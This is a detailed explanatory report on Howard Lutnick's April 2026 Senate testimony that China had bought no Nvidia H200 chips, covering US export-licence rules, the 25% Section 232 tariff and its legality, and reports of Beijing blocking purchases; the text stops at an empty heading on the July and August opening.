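# Lutnick's April 2026 testimony that no Nvidia H200 chips had been sold to China

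## What Lutnick told the Senate and what the H200 is

On 22 April 2026, US Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick told a Senate subcommittee that Chinese companies had not bought any H200 chips, and he attributed this to the Chinese government. The H200, made by the American company Nvidia, is a processor that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Washington had kept chips of this class out of China since 2022, mainly because it feared they would help the Chinese military. President Donald Trump reversed that policy for the H200 in December 2025, and the Commerce Department wrote the change into its rules in January 2026. People have since argued over whether Beijing or Washington held up the sales, and whether the United States should have allowed them.

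### The hearing

Lutnick testified at a budget hearing. The official record, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *A Review of the President's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), lists him as the only witness and Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, as chair. Moran's subcommittee funds the Commerce Department, and much of the session was about rural broadband, fisheries and weather forecasting. Three Democrats asked about China's access to American technology.

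Senator Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire was the first to raise chip sales to China, according to the full transcript in Rev's *Commerce Department Budget Hearing*. She reminded Lutnick that he had said at his confirmation hearing that he wanted to stop China from using American tools to compete with America. She asked whether the administration would now stop chip sales that would advance China's military modernisation. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, had told another Senate committee the day before that he worried about China getting such chips.

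Lutnick did not make that promise. He spoke of "a delicate balance in the relationship with China", which he said Trump understood best and managed through his good relations with President Xi Jinping. He did give an assurance that "we are not selling our best chips to China under any circumstance." He said the chips in question were years old and did not belong to Nvidia's Blackwell line. He added that the Chinese "have not bought any as of today".

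Shaheen, who had run out of time, urged him to look at the intelligence, which she thought contradicted his account of what the United States was selling. Her meaning is unclear. The Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn't sending China 'best chips' despite Chinese demand* (2026) took her to mean that top-quality chips were going to China. She may also have meant that the H200 was more useful to the Chinese military than Lutnick's description suggested. The Examiner printed his "as of today" line as a reply to her, but in the transcript the line comes before her remark, which he never answered.

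Chris Coons of Delaware returned to the subject about 25 minutes later, asking about the H200 by name. He asked how many the department had licensed for export, how many more it intended to license, and why Lutnick was confident that chips sold to a company like Alibaba would not reach the People's Liberation Army. Lutnick began to describe "the process" and to say that the H200 was not in the top category. Coons interrupted to say that the chips were still far better than anything China could otherwise get. In the reply that made the news, Lutnick then said that Chinese cloud companies wanted the chips, but the central government had not let them buy any because it was "trying to keep their investment focused on their own domestic industry".

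Coons asked Lutnick to confirm that no H200s had gone to companies that might pass them to the military. "That's my understanding as I sit here with you today," Lutnick replied. Coons called this encouraging and said he hoped the administration would reverse its decision and license no H200 sales.

A Commerce Secretary ought to know whether any H200s had been sold, though Lutnick offered only his understanding. His account of Beijing's motives is weaker evidence, since he cited no Chinese official or document. Reuters, in a report carried by The Standard, cited sources who blamed disagreements over the terms of sale in both countries. Lutnick also did not give the number of chips his department had licensed, the one figure it certainly held. Coons's interruption may be part of the reason, but Lutnick did not return to the question.

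Chris Van Hollen of Maryland asked about a related measure, the affiliates rule. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that American firms need a licence to supply with controlled goods. A listed company can try to get round this by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 the department extended the restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, which would have covered thousands more Chinese firms. It suspended the rule for a year that November as part of a trade truce with China.

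Van Hollen wanted a commitment to bring the rule back. Lutnick called it "a smart thing for the United States of America to consider" but said it was part of the balance of the whole trade agreement, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer were handling. "I focus on the rest of the world," he said. Van Hollen complained that every official he asked sent him to another one. Reuters interpreted the answer as a retreat from an earlier pledge to reimpose the rule in November 2026, and so far that interpretation has been correct. The suspension was due to end on 9 November, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends it through 10 January 2027.

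### What the chip does and where it stands

An AI model is stored as a very large set of numbers. A computer produces each piece of an answer by multiplying and adding with those numbers. Training repeats this process over enormous amounts of text and adjusts the numbers to improve the output. An ordinary processor handles only a few such operations at a time, while an AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), handles thousands. Developers connect thousands of GPUs into a cluster.

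A chip's usefulness depends heavily on how fast it calculates and how fast it can fetch numbers from its memory. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a study by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, explains that calculating speed usually limits training, while memory bandwidth usually limits the running of finished models. A rough calculation shows why. A model of 70 billion numbers, stored at 8 bits each, fills 70 gigabytes. In a simple design the chip must read all of them to produce one fragment of a word for one user. The H200 reads 4.8 terabytes a second, so it can get through the model about 68 times a second, and faster arithmetic would not raise that ceiling. (Operators get round it in part by serving many users on each pass.)

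US export rules measure calculating speed by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. SemiAnalysis' *B200 vs H200* lists the H200 at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a TPP of about 15,800. IFP put that at almost ten times the limit in the export rules of late 2025.

Nvidia's most recent generations of data-centre chips are Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. The first Hopper chip, the H100, came out in 2022. Nvidia (2023) announced the H200 on 13 November 2023, about two and a half years before the hearing. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but newer memory, with 141 gigabytes of capacity, nearly double the H100's, and 1.4 times the bandwidth. Nvidia claims that the H200 gives answers 1.9 times as fast as the H100 when running Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters.

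The H20 is a Hopper chip that Nvidia deliberately weakened so it could be sold in China. IFP rates the H200 at almost six times the power of the H20, which matches the figure Coons used at the hearing. The B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, has 180 gigabytes of memory, reads 8 terabytes a second and does 8-bit arithmetic about 2.3 times as fast as the H200. It can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which doubles its speed when a developer can accept the lower precision. Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, had not been released when Trump made his decision, but its release has since left the H200 two generations behind. Rubin was on sale by November 2026 and had brought in about $20 billion in its first quarter, as Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

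Lutnick was right that the United States was not offering its best chips, but it is less clear how reassuring that is. In December 2025, IFP, which warned against large sales, found that 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters ran mainly on Hopper chips. A buyer can also make up for a weaker chip by buying more of them, in which case the useful measure is performance per dollar. By that measure, IFP put the H200 at 70% of the B300, the top Blackwell chip, for 8-bit training and about level with it for memory bandwidth.

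The H200 also outperforms the Ascend 910C, which IFP considered the best Chinese chip at the time, with about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth. Huawei, which designs the Ascend line, did not plan to match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. These figures date from the end of 2025, and the H200 has fallen further behind the best American chips since then. How long it stays ahead of Huawei's chips depends on whether Huawei keeps to its plan.

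### How an export licence works

American companies can export most goods without a licence, but they may need one for products on the Commerce Control List, many of which have both civilian and military uses. An export licence allows a named exporter to send a stated quantity of a product to a named buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues these licences under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. At a House hearing the day after his Senate appearance, Lutnick called BIS "the frontline" against Chinese attempts to get American chips, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026).

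The exporter applies to BIS, and the State, Defense and Energy Departments then comment on the application in a stage called interagency review. The outcome depends a good deal on BIS's policy for the product and destination. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the application unless there is a strong reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, it judges each application on its merits against stated conditions. BIS can open or close a market by switching between these policies, without changing the list of controlled products.

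A licence permits a sale, but it does not oblige anyone to buy. Between the permission and the money lie several steps, and a chip can stop at any of them:

- BIS has *licensed* a chip when it has given Nvidia permission to export it to a particular buyer.
- The buyer has *ordered* it when it has placed a purchase order, which it may do before or after the licence comes through.
- Nvidia has *shipped* it when the chip is on its way.
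- Nvidia has *sold* it, in the strict sense, when the company records the revenue in its accounts.

Lutnick spoke of chips "bought" and "sold", and neither confirmed nor denied that any licences existed. In a letter that his office published on 5 May, Coons wrote that Lutnick had noted that the department had licensed the chips, but the transcript contains no such statement. The letter is in *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick's statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026).

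Chips can be ordered or licensed for export without having been delivered, so statements about the trade that sound contradictory can all be true. Shortly before the hearing, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had said that Chinese customers had placed orders. The Star's *China bought zero H200 chips 'as of today', says Lutnick* treated the difference between this and Lutnick's zero as a mystery, but orders without deliveries would account for both. In July 2026, the Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. Licences had already been granted when Quaggin (2026) reported this in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, so a count of licences would have given a very different impression of the trade from a count of deliveries.

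### The controls from 2022 to 2025

The first Trump administration mostly restricted particular Chinese companies, especially Huawei, a telecoms and chip firm. In October 2022 the Biden administration went further and restricted exports of a class of chips to any buyer in China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) traces what followed, largely a contest between the officials writing the rules and Nvidia's chip designers.

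The 2022 controls covered the H100 and its predecessor, the A100. Nvidia responded with the H800 and A800, which were legal to export because it had cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for its language model. In 2023 BIS extended the controls to the A800 and H800 by basing them on a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, which is roughly its processing speed per unit area of silicon. Nvidia announced the H20 that November. The H20 has fewer processing cores but keeps fast memory, so it is better suited to running models than to training them. In 2024 BIS restricted exports to China of the kind of fast memory it uses.

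In its last days, the Biden administration tried to limit Chinese access to chips through other countries. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided countries into three tiers. It exempted 18 close partners from licensing, limited total computing power for most other countries, and applied a presumption of denial to China, Russia and North Korea. The rule also targeted remote access, in which a customer rents computing power from a data centre abroad without receiving the chips. The second Trump administration rescinded the rule.

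The new administration's handling of the H20 was less consistent. In spring 2025 it told Nvidia that selling the chip to China required a licence, which in practice stopped the trade. In August BIS approved sales of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service said these terms might pose a legal problem, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a federal statute forbids BIS from charging fees for licences.

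After Washington's approval, the Chinese government raised security concerns about the H20. It also effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip designed for China. In September, China's market regulator announced that Nvidia had broken the terms of a 2020 antitrust decision. By December, according to IFP, Chinese regulators had banned imports of both chips, ostensibly to promote domestic ones.

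This episode makes Lutnick's April 2026 explanation plausible, since Beijing had already turned away a chip that Washington was willing to sell, but it does not show that Beijing also turned away the H200. The H20 was a weakened product, and the Congressional Research Service thought China might be using its objections to press for something better. IFP wrote just before the H200 decision that Beijing had not restricted that chip, and it expected high demand from Chinese companies.

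### Trump's announcement of December 2025

In November 2025 the administration decided against exporting the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip. The next candidate was the H200, an older chip that had not been weakened for the Chinese market. On 8 December, after weeks of deliberation with his advisers, Trump announced on his social media site that Nvidia could ship it to "approved customers" in China. He wrote that he had told Xi, who had "responded positively". Boak (2025) reported in *Trump says he'll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to 'approved customers'* that Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off limits and that the Commerce Department was finalising the details for AMD and Intel.

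The government's share was to rise from 15% to 25%. Trump wrote only that this would "be paid to the United States" and did not say who would pay it or under what law. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) called it a surcharge, and in January it took the form of a tariff. Trump also attacked the Biden-era controls for making American companies spend billions on "degraded" products. That is a fair description of how the H800 and H20 came about.

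Nvidia welcomed the decision and said that having the Commerce Department vet commercial customers would "strike a thoughtful balance" between economic and security interests. Politicians and analysts of both parties who want tighter limits on technology sales to China feared that the chips would strengthen the Chinese military. TRT World's *Trump says US will allow Nvidia H200 AI chip shipments to China* (2025) noted the same day that Congress might oppose the sales and that the Chinese authorities might hamper them.

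The post itself did not license any chips, and applications to send H200s to China still faced a presumption of denial until BIS changed its rule in January 2026.

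## What a legal sale to China required

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its rule on 13 January 2026, five weeks after Trump's post, and the change took effect on 15 January. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) moved applications to export the H200 and similar chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. This did not guarantee anyone a licence, and exporters that did not meet a list of conditions still faced the presumption of denial. BIS expected the change to bring about 100 more applications a year.

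The new policy covered only exports from the United States to users in Macau or China, which in US export rules includes Hong Kong. The law firm Covington, in *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), pointed out that BIS kept the presumption of denial for the same chips when they came from any other country or changed hands inside China. BIS also kept it for Chinese companies' operations abroad, so Alibaba had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in China than for one in Singapore. The chip also had to be on sale in the United States already when the rule came out, which kept Nvidia from designing new chips to fall just below the policy's limits, as it had done with earlier rules.

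### The two ceilings

To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Trump's tariff proclamation of the same week, the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), includes the formula for TPP:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

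MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions, that the chip can theoretically do per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third (A × B + C). The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Their advertised speeds already include this doubling, so the TPP is the advertised speed multiplied by the bit length. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. Some manufacturers advertise higher speeds for chips that can skip zeros in a calculation, but the formula excludes those higher speeds.

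*BIS Reverses Course*, by the data-centre company Introl, gives the H200's speed on 16-bit numbers as 989.5 trillion operations a second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The TPP is the same on 8-bit numbers, because the chip is twice as fast at half the bit length. AMD's MI325X does about 1,300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of about 20,800. The B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, is about 2.3 times as fast as the H200 on 8-bit numbers, which puts its TPP at around 36,000. Its 4-bit mode does not raise the TPP, because it doubles the speed but halves the bit length.

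| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both ceilings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| MI325X | about 20,800 | 6,000 | Yes |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

AMD's MI325X comes within about 1% of the TPP ceiling of 21,000, so BIS probably chose that number to let the chip through. Both ceilings apply to each chip individually, and BIS limited the number of chips separately.

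### Supply and volume

The exporter has to show that selling to China will not delay any American customer's order for any of its advanced chips, not just the H200. If selling H200s to China would delay an order for Blackwell chips in Texas, Nvidia could not make the sale.

The exporter must also certify that production for China will not use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. (A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs.) Taken literally, this is hard to promise, because when a foundry is running at full capacity, almost anything it makes for China displaces something else. The rule allows for normal lead times on orders, but it has no test for when capacity counts as diverted.

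The rule's introduction and its binding text measure the limit on volume differently. In the introduction, BIS says the number of products shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half the number the exporter has shipped for use in the United States. The binding text sets the limit by computing power, measured as total processing performance (TPP). The TPP exported to China or Macau may be "no more than 50 percent of the aggregate TPP" that American customers have received for domestic use between the product's first commercial shipment and the date of the application.

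The two versions set the same limit for the H200 alone, since every H200 has the same TPP. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The allowance is based on all American sales of the chip to date, so Nvidia started with about two years of sales to count, and it grows with each new American sale.

The binding text is less clear about which sales to China count. It refers to advanced chips in general for China, but to "the same" product for American sales. If BIS counted the H20s that Nvidia had already sold to China, Nvidia could sell fewer H200s there. The introduction refers to a single product for both countries, which suggests that BIS did not mean to count the H20s. Either way, outsiders cannot easily work out the allowance, because the exporter reports its American sales to the government and the rule does not provide for publishing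 them.

### Who could use the chips

The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence users, or for work on missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Companies on the Entity List may not take part in the transaction, and a buyer may not give any of these parties remote access to the chips.

These bars do not include the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which names firms the Pentagon says are tied to China's armed forces. BIS later approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chips for China, including some for Alibaba and Tencent, which are both on the list, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

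The buyer must describe how it screens customers and physically protects the chips. If it rents out computing power, the exporter must also give BIS a list of the intended remote users located or headquartered in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. For a Chinese cloud company, that would be most of its customers. The exporter depends on the buyer for much of this information, so inaccurate answers would weaken the screening.

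A cloud company and its customers also may not transfer the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of a model trained on the chips to a user not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. They may not give a barred party remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips either. Many Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition on weights would stop them from doing this with a model they had trained on rented H200s. Reuters' sources said in April that disagreements over terms of sale were among the reasons for the lack of deliveries.

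These conditions applied to chips inside China. A separate BIS rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides such companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. By the formula above, 758 H200s exceed that threshold.

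### Why the chips went through the United States

Nvidia's H200s come from Taiwan. Shipping them directly to China would have been much quicker than sending them through the United States, but BIS would have treated a direct shipment as an export from abroad and reviewed the license application with a presumption of denial. The chips also had to be tested in the United States before they went to China.

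The testing must be done by an independent laboratory that has its headquarters in the United States, is free of Chinese control and has no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. The laboratory checks that the chip's processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed are no higher than the exporter stated in its application. The exporter sends the laboratory's certificate to BIS before shipping. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another laboratory.

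The Department of Commerce wrote in its press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), that the tests would verify the product's "performance and security". The rule itself requires the laboratory only to confirm technical specifications, not to search for hidden functions or for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

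The detour also gave the government a way to collect its 25%. After Trump's December announcement, TechInformed reported that the fee would be an import tax, due when the chips arrived from Taiwan for their security review. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) cites media reports that it is "widely accepted" that collecting the money was the reason for holding the review in the United States.

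The details of the rule support this view. Every chip has to be shipped to the United States, even though the laboratory may test only a sample from each batch. BIS can supervise an American laboratory more easily than a Taiwanese one, which is a reason to test in the United States, but it could have required only the samples to be shipped.

### The 25% tariff

Trump signed the tariff proclamation on 14 January, using Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. That section allows a president to adjust imports that threaten national security. The duty is 25% of a product's value, and it applies to two narrow ranges of chips:

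- a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second, which takes in the H200
- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes a second, which the White House evidently meant for the MI325X

The law firm Gibson Dunn wrote in *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that the rule and the tariff appeared designed to cover the same chips. The BIS rule and the White House fact sheet on the tariff both name the H200 and the MI325X, but the technical limits in the rule and the proclamation do not quite match. The older H100 has the same processor as the H200, and so the same TPP, but its memory bandwidth of about 3,400 gigabytes a second is below both BIS's ceiling and the range for the tariff. On paper, Nvidia could have applied to send H100s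 to China by the same route without owing the 25% tariff.

Most chips that stay in the United States are exempt from the duty. The exemptions cover large data centres, repairs, research, start-ups, the public sector, and consumer and industrial uses outside data centres, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026), by another law firm, White & Case, summarises the duty as falling on chips "not intended for use in the United States".

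Importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export the goods, through a refund called drawback. Trump's proclamation rules this out. Otherwise Nvidia could have claimed a refund as soon as the chips left for China.

### One batch from factory to buyer

Suppose a Chinese cloud company orders 1,000 H200s. Nvidia collects the company's descriptions of its security and customer screening, adds its own figures on American sales and supply, and applies to BIS. The application then goes through interagency review. Transport Topics' *Trump Backs Nvidia Deal With China, Adds Chip Tariff* said the wait for a licence would likely be weeks or months.

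Once BIS grants the licence, the chips can travel from Taiwan to the United States, where the importer pays the duty. The laboratory picks its sample, runs the tests and issues a certificate, which Nvidia passes on to BIS. The chips can then leave for China, where customs must let them in before the buyer can install them.

The duty depends on the value the importer declares to US customs, which Nvidia has not made public for these chips. A price from inside China allows a rough estimate. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reported that a university procurement result from October 2026 listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or a little over $60,000 at about seven yuan to the dollar. If the importer declared that value, the duty would be 109,337.50 yuan a chip, or about 109 million yuan for the batch.

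That is probably too high, because a price in China may already include the duty. If it does, and there are no other costs or mark-ups, the declared value is 437,350 ÷ 1.25 = 349,880 yuan. The duty is then 87,470 yuan a chip (20% of what the buyer pays), or about 87 million yuan for the batch. The true figure could be much lower still, because sellers in China add their own margins and by late October one quote there for a server with eight H200s was roughly triple its level a year earlier.

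The duty also applies to larger products that contain the chip, so an importer who brought in the batch as finished servers would pay 25% of the full value of the servers.

Nvidia has to pay the duty before it sells the chips in China, according to Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* (2026). If Beijing then rejects the batch, Nvidia can send the chips to another country with permission, but it has no right to a refund.

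### Whether the charge was legal

The government could not simply charge Nvidia a share of its exports. The Constitution's Export Clause provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Export Control Reform Act also forbids any fee "in connection with" the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application. The Congressional Research Service raised both problems in 2025 over the government's 15% share of H20 sales. Its March 2026 analysis examined whether an import tariff avoids them but reached no firm conclusion.

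The argument for the tariff is that it falls on chips as they enter the country, and Section 232 lets presidents tax imports. The Supreme Court upheld licence fees on imports under that section in 1976. In February 2026, it ruled that a different law did not authorise Trump's tariffs but noted that Section 232 does authorise duties.

Defenders can also argue that this is not purely a charge on exports, because it might apply to some chips for American use and would not apply to an H200 made in America. The proclamation partly supports the first point, because it exempts a data centre only if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. A smaller one might have to pay unless it qualified for another exemption. The second point is hypothetical for now. Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade policy, notes that the United States has no capacity to manufacture either the H200 or the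 MI325X.

Opponents reply that the label on the charge should not decide the matter. The Supreme Court has read the Export Clause broadly. It struck down a tax on the shipping documents for exported goods and twice struck down taxes on insurance for export cargoes, although none of these taxes fell on the goods themselves. But it allowed a general income tax on a company that mostly exported. A tax violates the clause if it applies to goods on their way out of the country or is imposed because someone intends to export them.

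The H200s bound for China would probably never enter the United States if BIS did not require them to. The duty therefore looks much like a tax on goods already on their way to a foreign buyer. The government would also struggle to defend it as a fee for services, because courts expect such a fee to roughly match the service provided, and the duty rises with the value of the chips.

The scope of the ban on licence fees depends on how broadly "in connection with" applies. The Congressional Research Service found no court decision interpreting it. The timing supports the opponents' case, because the tariff and the new licence policy took effect on the same day and carried out a single bargain that Trump announced in December.

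It is also debatable whether Section 232 covers this tariff. The section requires a finding that imports threaten national security, and Lutnick sent Trump a report with that finding on 22 December 2025, two weeks after Trump announced the 25%. The threat described in the report was America's dependence on foreign chips. Taxing chips that stop in the country for testing does little to reduce that dependence, though a tariff could in theory encourage companies to make their export chips in America. Courts have usually given presidents some latitude in such matters.

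The defence is therefore stronger on the form of the charge than on its purpose, and a ruling would depend on which the court gave more weight. A court may never rule on the question. Nvidia and AMD have little reason to sue, because the government could refuse them licences if they won. The Congressional Research Service was unsure who else would have the right to bring a case. An article in Lawfare argues that this right would extend to rival chipmakers, cloud and AI companies facing stronger Chinese competition, and American customers whose chip orders suffered.

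Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware in January 2026, claiming that the government may not demand payment in connection with an export licence. They asked only for access to company records, so a win would not have cancelled the tariff. Congress could amend the law to settle whether licence fees are legal, but it cannot authorise a tax that the Export Clause forbids.

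## The explanation that Beijing blocked the purchases

Lutnick blamed the Chinese side for the lack of sales. A chip that met every American condition still had to get through Chinese customs. The strongest version of his explanation is that China's cloud companies wanted H200s and were ready to spend tens of billions of dollars on them, but the Chinese government wanted them to buy chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers instead. On this account, the government therefore withheld permission to buy, which an American licence could not override.

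Lutnick had said the same at a House hearing in late February, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Secretary says Nvidia still hasn't sold any H200 AI GPUs* (2026). Most evidence for and against his account comes from news reports based on anonymous sources.

### What the companies wanted

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Alibaba approached Nvidia about the H200 within two days of Trump's December announcement. Reuters' *Alibaba, ByeDance Eager for H200 Chips* (2025) cites four people briefed on the matter, two of whom said the companies would place large orders if Beijing agreed. One also said the companies were worried about supply. Nvidia was then making very few H200s because it had turned to its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, according to two people familiar with its supply chain who were cited in The Standard's *ByteDance, Alibaba keen to order Nvidia H200 chips after Trump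 green light*.

Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by the end of December, at around $27,000 each, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock, according to Reuters' sources cited in The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. Those orders would be worth about $54 billion. Real demand may have been lower, because buyers who expect a shortage often ask for more than they need. But Alibaba and ByteDance were each ready to order more than 200,000, according to a Bloomberg report cited in 3DTested's *China expected to approve H200 imports in early 2026, report claims*. Those two orders alone would have taken more than half of Nvidia's stock.

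The companies wanted the chips mainly for training. Chinese chips could already do some of the work of running finished models, but Reuters described the H200 as far more efficient than Huawei's Ascend 910C for training large models. Nvidia's software, which many developers already use, also made the chips more appealing.

Prices suggest that the companies still could not get enough chips late in 2026. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). That is about 750,000 yuan a chip, or a little over $100,000, about four times the price in the December orders. The comparison is rough because the server price includes other parts and comes from an unofficial market.

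### Why a government might refuse chips its companies need

A company choosing chips mostly compares what it can buy now, while a government also has to consider what the company will be able to buy in five years. Washington had already cut China off from Nvidia's best chips, and for several months in 2025 even from the H20. China needs its own chipmakers to be safe from another cut-off. Those chipmakers need large customers, whose orders pay for the next designs and whose engineers find faults in the current ones. Two million H200s could have taken many of those customers away. No single cloud company has much reason to accept a worse chip for the good of the industry, so the government has to push it to do so.

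Trump administration officials similarly argued that selling the H200 would discourage Huawei and other Chinese competitors from redoubling their efforts to catch up, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China*. If the officials were right, Beijing had a good reason to keep the chips out.

But a complete refusal would have slowed Chinese AI development. In a December report carried by LexisNexis (2025), an industry observer said cloud companies were "lobbying the government to relax restrictions" and that Chinese demand for AI exceeded what local chipmakers could produce. The lobbying also supports Lutnick's account, since the companies evidently thought their own government was an obstacle.

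Chinese officials considered a compromise that would require companies to buy Chinese chips in a set ratio to their H200s, two people told Reuters. Chinese chipmakers would keep their customers, and cloud companies could still train AI models on Nvidia's chips. Reuters did not report a ratio or say that the government had adopted the idea.

### From the December meetings to the customs order

Before Trump's announcement, Beijing had barred state-funded data centres and Chinese technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, according to Reuters reports. On 9 December, the research firm Trivium China (2025) quoted a Financial Times report in which two people said that, after the announcement, regulators were discussing "limited access" to the H200. Buyers would probably have to apply for approval and explain why Chinese suppliers could not meet their needs. The regulators had not made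 a final decision.

The next day, officials called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent and asked how many H200s they would need. Liu described the meetings for the news site The Information in *China Weighs Nvidia Chip Purchase in Emergency Meetings With Tech Companies*. MLex predicted in *China to weigh AI gains with self-reliance, security* (2025) that Beijing would let companies buy the chips under certain conditions but keep state systems on Chinese hardware.

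In early January, Bloomberg's sources expected Beijing to approve commercial purchases soon, but *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (Nusca, 2026) relayed a report that officials had told companies to stop ordering for the time being.

On 13 January, the day BIS changed its rule, Chinese officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy H200s unless necessary. That week, the customs authorities told customs agents, who clear goods for importers, that the chips could not enter China. Three people briefed on the matter told Reuters about the customs order, and two of them and another source described the meetings. One said that the officials' wording was "so severe that it is basically a ban for now".

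This is the best evidence of a Chinese block in the first months of the year. Several people described it within days, three months before Lutnick testified, so they were not offering an explanation to support his testimony. The same sources said the authorities had given no reasons and had not indicated whether the measure was permanent. Reuters could not establish whether it applied to orders companies had already placed. The Information reported that Beijing would make exceptions in special circumstances, such as research with universities.

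### The approvals that led to no deliveries

Two weeks later, Beijing appeared to relent. Four people told Reuters that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had received approval to buy more than 400,000 H200s between them, and that other companies were waiting for approval. The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200* also reports that the approvals came with conditions that officials were still deciding.

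The AI company DeepSeek then received a similar approval, according to two people cited in The Standard's *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips*. They said China's industry and commerce ministries had approved all four companies. One said the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, was setting the conditions. Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in Taipei on 29 January that his company had not heard of any approvals and that he thought China was still finalising the licence.

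Semafor's *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports* (2026) interpreted the approvals as a sign of warmer relations before Trump's planned April visit. But a company could do little with an approval whose conditions did not yet exist, because committing billions of dollars before seeing them would have been reckless.

Huang sounded more confident by 17 March. According to the letter Senator Coons sent Lutnick in May, Huang told reporters that Nvidia had the necessary approvals from both governments and was restarting production for China. Five weeks after Huang's remarks, Lutnick testified that Beijing had not let companies buy the chips. To Coons, the two statements appeared to contradict each other.

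They may have been talking about different things. Beijing could have approved some purchases in principle while customs kept the chips out, or it could have approved only a few buyers. Lutnick could also have been working from an outdated account. Neither man has explained why their accounts differ.

Nvidia's next public statement supported Lutnick's account. In May, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said the H200 had yet to bring in any revenue from China and that the company did not know whether China would allow any imports (Bloomberg, in The Straits Times, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*, 2026). Nvidia therefore left this revenue out of its forecast. Her statement is stronger evidence than most of the anonymous reports because she was speaking on the record about her own company, which could have faced legal trouble for misleading investors.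 However, it concerns the outlook in May and does not explain why no chips had arrived by April.

### The limited opening of July and August

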